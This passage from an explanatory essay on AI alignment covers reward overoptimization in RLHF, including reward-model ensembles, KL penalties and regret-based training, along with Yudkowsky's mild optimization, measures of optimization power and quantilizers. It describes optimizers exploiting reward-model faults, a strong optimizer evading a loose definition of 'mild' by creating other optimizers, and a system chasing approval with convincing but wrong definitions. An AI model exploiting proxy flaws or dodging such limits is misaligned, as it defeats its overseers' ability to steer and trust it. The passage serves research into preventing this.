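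The rule requires knowing how much each feature matters, while Neth's "chill optimization" requires only knowing whether V is rising or falling. Changing the proxy each time optimization stops can achieve more than stopping alone.

In the example of happiness and beauty, suppose the world starts with 3 units of each, and people notice a decline only once V has dropped 0.1 below its peak. Optimizing happiness alone raises V from 6 to 6.58 and then lowers it to 6.48, at which point people switch the proxy to beauty. V then rises to its maximum of 6.64 and falls to 6.54, and they switch back. From then on V moves between 6.54 and 6.64, whereas optimizing happiness without stopping would have left it at 4.25.

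This works because beauty can become the next proxy. If nobody can measure beauty at all, people can only stop optimizing. Neth similarly points out that several proxies used at once may all omit the same feature. The method also works only if people can reverse the decline. In the railway example, people might not learn that the proxy is wrong until the crash.

### Several reward models and a small penalty

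Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct experimental test of the combination in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They repeated Gao's experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of human raters. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data, and used all five together as the proxy. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, because human raters disagree about a quarter of the time.

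They tried three ways of combining the five scores. The table shows the result of each for an answer that one model overrates and for an answer that all five rate the same.

| Rule | Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7 | Scores of 2.5 from all five |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 2.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1 | 2.5 |

An optimizer that uses the average selects the first answer, so it can exploit a fault in a single model. The other two rules select the second answer.

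With best-of-n selection among up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules, but it did decline under averaging when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but did not remove it. Combining them with a weak limit on optimization, a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, did remove it, with no noticeable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent the decline, and that made the final result much worse.

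Coste and colleagues stopped training after 3,000 steps, so the decline might have appeared later. They also used the gold model to pick the best penalty, which a developer can't do. An ensemble also helps only where its members make different mistakes. If two models each overrate one answer in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both overrate only one answer in a million. But if they learned the same mistake from the same data, the second model doesn't help catch it.

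*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) later reduced the computation an ensemble needs by giving one reward model three outputs instead of training three models. It reached a similar gold score.

More recent work connects the target and the limit in theory. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start with a reward model that gives a range of possible rewards r for each answer. They show that training with a KL penalty of weight β should then use the reward

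−β · log( average of e^(−r/β) )

The formula gives roughly the average of the possible rewards when β is large and roughly the lowest when β is small. For scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, it gives 2.82 at β = 10, 2.22 at β = 1 and 2.02 at β = 0.1. So developers who keep the model close to its starting point can use the average reward, and those who loosen the limit should be more pessimistic. At β = 0.01, the weight that worked for Coste's group, the formula is never more than 0.02 above the lowest of five scores, which is consistent with the lowest-score rule working well there.

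Pessimism can go too far, though. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that keeping a model near its starting point also blocks real improvements. They instead assume that the true rewards for the answers to a prompt may differ from the proxy's by up to δ in total. For each possible set of true rewards, they measure how far the model falls short of the best it could have done under those rewards, and they train it to keep the largest shortfall small.

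This limits optimization without an explicit limit. Suppose there are two possible answers, which the proxy scores at 1 and 0.8. If δ is 0.1, the errors are too small to change which answer is better, and the model should always give the first. If δ is 0.5, it should give the first answer 70 percent of the time, and if δ is 2, 55 percent. In the main experiment, the best gold score was 1.43 with this method, against 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms. Training against the worst possible reward, without the comparison, reached 0.79. The method still uses KL divergence, but only to estimate how far the model has moved and so how large δ should be.

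### Does the limit need an exact definition?

Yudkowsky recommends using both strategies, with mild optimization as a fallback. In the article on LessWrong's mild optimization page, he advises designers to make every part of a system as sound as possible, tolerate no known flaws, and then add mildness in case there is an unknown one. He says they should never plan to rely on the fallback. He also recommends combining mildness with low impact and a small, achievable goal, because each guards against failures that the others allow.

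In the experiments above, Coste's group used the penalty to make up for reward models that they knew were faulty, which Yudkowsky's rule forbids. The rule suits systems that could do irreparable harm, but a limit that fails does much less harm in a chatbot that people can retrain.

A fallback also has to work when the rest fails. By Yudkowsky's own argument, a strong optimizer will find any gap between what "mild" means and what the designers wrote down. The article lists some cases a definition must handle. Building a second AI that optimizes hard should not count as mild, even if building it takes little effort, but building one as mild as the first might be acceptable. If the agent knowingly lets another optimizer arise, inside itself or elsewhere, that optimizer's power should count towards the agent's total.

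Adding up optimization power in this way requires a measure of it, and researchers do not have a satisfactory one. Yudkowsky's count of bits records only the ranking of options, so an outcome in the top 1 percent counts as 6.6 bits whether it is slightly better than the rest or enormously better. A measure that uses the size of the scores can depend too much on the worst option. Suppose it rates an outcome by how far it lies along the range from worst to best. With options worth between 0 and 10, an outcome worth 5 scores 50 percent. Adding one option worth −990, which nobody would choose, raises that to 99.5 percent. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reports that the search for a measure less sensitive to the worst outcome continues. Its sequel, *Optimisation Measures* (August 2023), lists the properties such a measure should have and proves that no measure can have them all. It also presents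 a proposal by Garrabrant that gives up one of them.

So limiting optimization may need a true name of its own, an exact definition of "mild". If there isn't one, Wentworth's critics can't avoid the problem of exact definitions by limiting optimization instead of perfecting the target.

Part of the concept of optimization already has an exact form. For a single choice from a known base distribution, the largest factor by which any option becomes more likely is well defined, and Taylor proved that this factor determines the worst possible harm. This meets Wentworth's test for a true name. The concept has no exact form yet for helpers, successors and long sequences of choices. A system that can't build other systems or take many unsupervised steps hardly needs one, so an exact limit is already available for it. Optimization also seems easier to define than human values, since its definition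 doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

### Could limited systems find exact targets?

Gillen wanted a limited agent to help with alignment research. In this plan, people tightly limit the first powerful system and use it to help find a more permanent solution before they build anything stronger.

Proof checkers make part of the work of defining a target safe, even without a limit on optimization. If people propose a definition of a concept such as "goal", they can ask a system to prove that anything that satisfies it has the properties they expect, then verify the proof with a checker. People still have to judge whether the definition captures what they meant. The limit matters most at that step, because a system that optimizes for their approval might find a definition that is convincing but wrong.

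A quantilizer could help find the right definition, but in the worst case it is no safer per discovery than the researchers it imitates. Suppose one in a million of the researchers' attempts succeeds. A 1 percent quantilizer then needs at least 10,000 attempts on average. Each may do up to 100 times the hidden harm of an ordinary attempt, so the total could equal the harm of the million attempts the researchers would need on average. The quantilizer would still need only a hundredth as many attempts, and research on paper probably does very little hidden harm.

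Somebody would also have to recognize the right definition among thousands of candidates. If an expert needs a day to check each one, 10,000 candidates would take about 40 years of work. The system could do the first round of checking, but its judgement would be another proxy, and candidates that exploit its mistakes would also pass.
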